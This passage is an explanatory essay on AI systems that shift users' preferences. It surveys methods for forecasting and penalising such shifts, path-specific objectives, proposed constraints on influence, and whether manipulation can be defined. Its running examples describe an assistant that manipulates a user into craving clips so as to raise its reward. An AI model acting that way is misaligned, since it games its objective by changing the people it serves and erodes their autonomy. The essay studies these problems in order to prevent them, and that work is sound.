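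The method starts from records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. Researchers train a neural network to take a user's history and estimate what her preferences, u, will be at the next step. They can't observe u, so they combine the estimate with an assumed rule for how people with given preferences choose from a list:

P(she picks x) = Σ_u P(she picks x, given u and the list) · P(u, given her history).

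Training adjusts the network until its predicted picks resemble the real ones. The researchers can then test a recommender that nobody has used. The recommender produces a list, the network simulates the user's pick, the researchers add both to the user's history, and the process repeats. Many such runs forecast how the user's preferences would develop.

The next step is to decide which forecasts should worry the company. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They choose some courses of preference that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call safe shifts, and flag large departures from them. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. A less crude one is how a user's preferences would change if the recommender showed her items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. Their measure of departure is

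D = Σ E[value of her picks by the preferences she now has − value of the same picks by her safe preferences].

In each of the last ten months, the clips are worth 9 by Ana's new desire and 2 by her original one, so D is 70. If developers subtracted λ times D from her total satisfaction, the year of clips would score 94 − 70λ, and the cello would score higher once λ was above about 0.31. With λ at 1, the clips score 24, which is their worth by her original desire, so the full penalty amounts to evaluating everything by the safe preferences.

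It inherits the trouble with Derek too. With the illustrative scores above, poetry is worth −10 to him once he is a poet and 10 by his safe preferences, so D is −20 a step. Subtracting a negative number adds to the score, and the "penalty" would reward the assistant for making him a poet. (A developer could avoid this by penalising departures in either direction.)

In simulations, the forecasts were nearly as accurate as ones that used the true rules governing the simulated users. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a third trained to stay close to safe shifts. The third recommender still produced engagement. Its good score is unsurprising because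 the researchers trained it to avoid what they were measuring. The accuracy of the forecasts is the more useful result, but it depends on knowing how people choose, and simulated users may be much easier to predict than real ones.

The random baseline also isn't fully neutral, because the dispositions that count under it depend on the platform's catalogue. If most of the catalogue is short clips, a random recommender mostly shows short clips, and any taste users acquire from them counts as natural. In the simulation, preferences also drifted under the random recommender, towards the side opposite the one the long-term recommender favoured.

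### Ignoring reward that comes through changed desires

A system penalized for changing people still benefits from doing so if the gain exceeds the penalty. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove the gain.

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate interference can easily do harm. People's political beliefs might be an example. Developers would struggle to say which beliefs a system should encourage, and it might be unethical for them to try. Farquhar and colleagues would rather the system had no reason to influence those beliefs in any direction.

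Clips can raise the assistant's score along two causal paths. They please Ana directly, by whatever desires she has, and they change her desires so that later clips please her more. A path-specific objective counts only the first. To score an action a, the developers choose a default action ā and work out how Ana's desires would develop if the assistant took it. They also work out how a would change everything else. Then they score the second set of events by the first set of desires:

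score of a = reward if the assistant does a, with her desires as they would have been under ā.

If Ana would have kept her love of the cello under the default, each month of clips scores 2 and the year scores 24, so the craving doesn't raise the assistant's score. Farquhar and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that a causal diagram allows an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the system's action through that thing to the system's reward, and their objective removes that path.

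The assistant might still change her as a side effect of pleasing her today, so the method also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part must be unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others push them toward many different views. But proving stability is an open problem, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it seems to fail in Farquhar's own simulated recommender.

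The calculation is also hard to check. Nobody can observe Ana living with the clips while keeping the desires she would have had without them. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify such effects, so developers have to trust a causal model of how her desires work.

The default action determines whose dispositions count. If the default is to leave Ana alone, the assistant evaluates its actions by the desires she would have without its help. It also restarts the calculation from her current desires at each decision. If she wants clips by month six, even because of an earlier side effect, the assistant takes that desire as given and calculates how her desires would develop from there. This objective is less likely than initial reward to trap her in an old desire, but the assistant also accepts any desire it has already produced by accident.

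In 2024, Carroll and colleagues classed both 2022 methods with natural-shifts reward. They concluded that a system with such an objective isn't designed to help people's desires develop better than they would have without it, and that the objective can still reward harmful influence, as it does in Derek's case.

### Governing how preferences develop

The workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, from January 2026, keeps the comparison with a baseline but gives up on avoiding influence. It argues that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, so any assistant will shape them, and developers should govern how that happens. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, within five constraints:

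- Inner coherence: it must not set her short-term wants too much against her longer-term goals, her sense of who she is or her values.
- Reflective endorsement: she must not object too strongly to how things went when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay within some distance of where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect what she wants must not be expected to grow.
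- Empowerment: when the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The proposal also treats beliefs separately from preferences, whereas the 2024 model combines them in one cognitive state. Separating them would help against an assistant that talked Ana out of the cello with true but one-sided stories, because the stories would give her a false idea of her chances and so break the fourth constraint.

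Looking back from the end has the same weakness as final reward, because an assistant can pass by changing the person who looks back. Bounded influence is supposed to prevent this. If E(θₜ, π) is the average preference at time t under the system's policy and E(θₜ, π₀) the average under the baseline, then

distance between E(θₜ, π) and E(θₜ, π₀) ≤ δ at every t, and the sum of these distances ≤ B.

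On a scale from 0 for the cello to 1 for clips, suppose the baseline would keep Ana's desire at 0. Once she wants only clips, her distance from the baseline is 1 in each of ten months, and the sum is 10. A limit of δ = 0.2 would stop the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she can be from the baseline at any time. So it would also rule out an equally large change over ten years, including one from clips to the cello. Using averages could also hide large changes. If an approach had an even chance of pushing her strongly towards something or strongly away from it, the average might not move at all.

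The formulas can be repaired, but someone still has to choose the numbers in them. Setting δ to 1 and B to 12, for example, would leave Ana's assistant unconstrained for the year. *Constructive Alignment* describes the baseline and the limits as choices that reflect moral commitments, and suggests that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. It adds that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is not enough when they were heading for addiction or violence, because intervention may be needed to protect their agency. Someone then has to judge which courses of development are bad enough to interrupt, and the proposal doesn't specify who.

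A company that earns more when Ana watches clips is a poor choice to set the limits, although it will write the code. Ana could set them herself in January. That would respect her authority over her own life, but it would also give her January self power over her later selves, as initial reward does, so she would need a way to revise the limits that the assistant couldn't influence. A regulator could cap the amount of influence without choosing its direction. This is less intrusive than telling people what to want, but it would treat a gifted teacher and a slot machine alike if they changed people by the same amount.

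In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person can score what happens to her but can't directly score being changed. They suggest extending the reward function to cover moves from one cognitive state to another, which would help more. Ana could then say that she minds being turned into a clip-lover, whatever she would think of the clips afterwards. Developers would still have to decide whether to count her judgment from before the change or after it.

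### Whether anyone can define manipulation

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can define the difference between manipulation and honest advice precisely enough to build it into a very capable system. Such a definition would make all of this simpler, because developers could then just forbid manipulation and permit honest advice.

Comparing what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing doesn't give the definition, because true information also changes what people want. Telling Ana about her wrist condition might end her interest in the cello as surely as months of clips would. A developer might reply that the news changes only her plan, not her deeper wish to make music. That reply works for a closed shop or a bad wrist, but less well for a conversation about what makes a life worthwhile, which can change the deeper wish and may still be legitimate.

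Another approach is to require that the system's objective give no weight to what people end up wanting. Path-specific objectives are one version of this requirement, which comes close to capturing what many people dislike about manipulation. However, a good teacher cares whether her pupil understands, so she notices where he is confused and plans how to correct him. If she helps him understand how a string quartet fits together, he may well want to hear more quartets. A system that took no account of the effects of its explanations would probably explain things badly.

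The everyday idea of manipulation may also depend on a mistaken picture of free will. People tend to say that Ana was manipulated if her choice really came from the assistant rather than from her. But every choice has earlier causes, including upbringing, hunger and what someone happened to read that morning. The better a system can predict how each of these affects Ana, the harder it becomes to separate her own contribution from outside causes. People also call influence "manipulative" or not depending on whether they approve of it, and few salesmen use the word for themselves.

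The distinction can be useful without an exact boundary. Nobody can say exactly when a person becomes bald, but some people clearly are, and interrupted tunes that a company times for moments of boredom are a clear enough case of something objectionable. Courts and families manage such distinctions with judgement. But a system that gains from changing people will search for ways to do so that its definition of manipulation fails to cover. If the definition relies on what people find acceptable, the system may gradually change that too. Human judgement therefore seems good enough for today's clear cases, but a poor safeguard against a system with a strong incentive to get round it.

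### Developers' written rules

Companies that make chat assistants also give them rules in ordinary language, which leave room for judgement that a formula would not. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, and that influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late-2025 versions, tells a model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and to support users' ties with other people.

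The rule about reflection doesn't specify when the reflecting should happen. In January, Ana would reject a future of relying on her assistant for clips, but by December she might endorse it. The rule about disclosure avoids some of this difficulty, because an assistant can apply it before it has changed anyone. An assistant that would be reluctant to tell Ana in January that it planned to cut off each tune just before the end, so that she would want another, has a reason not to start.
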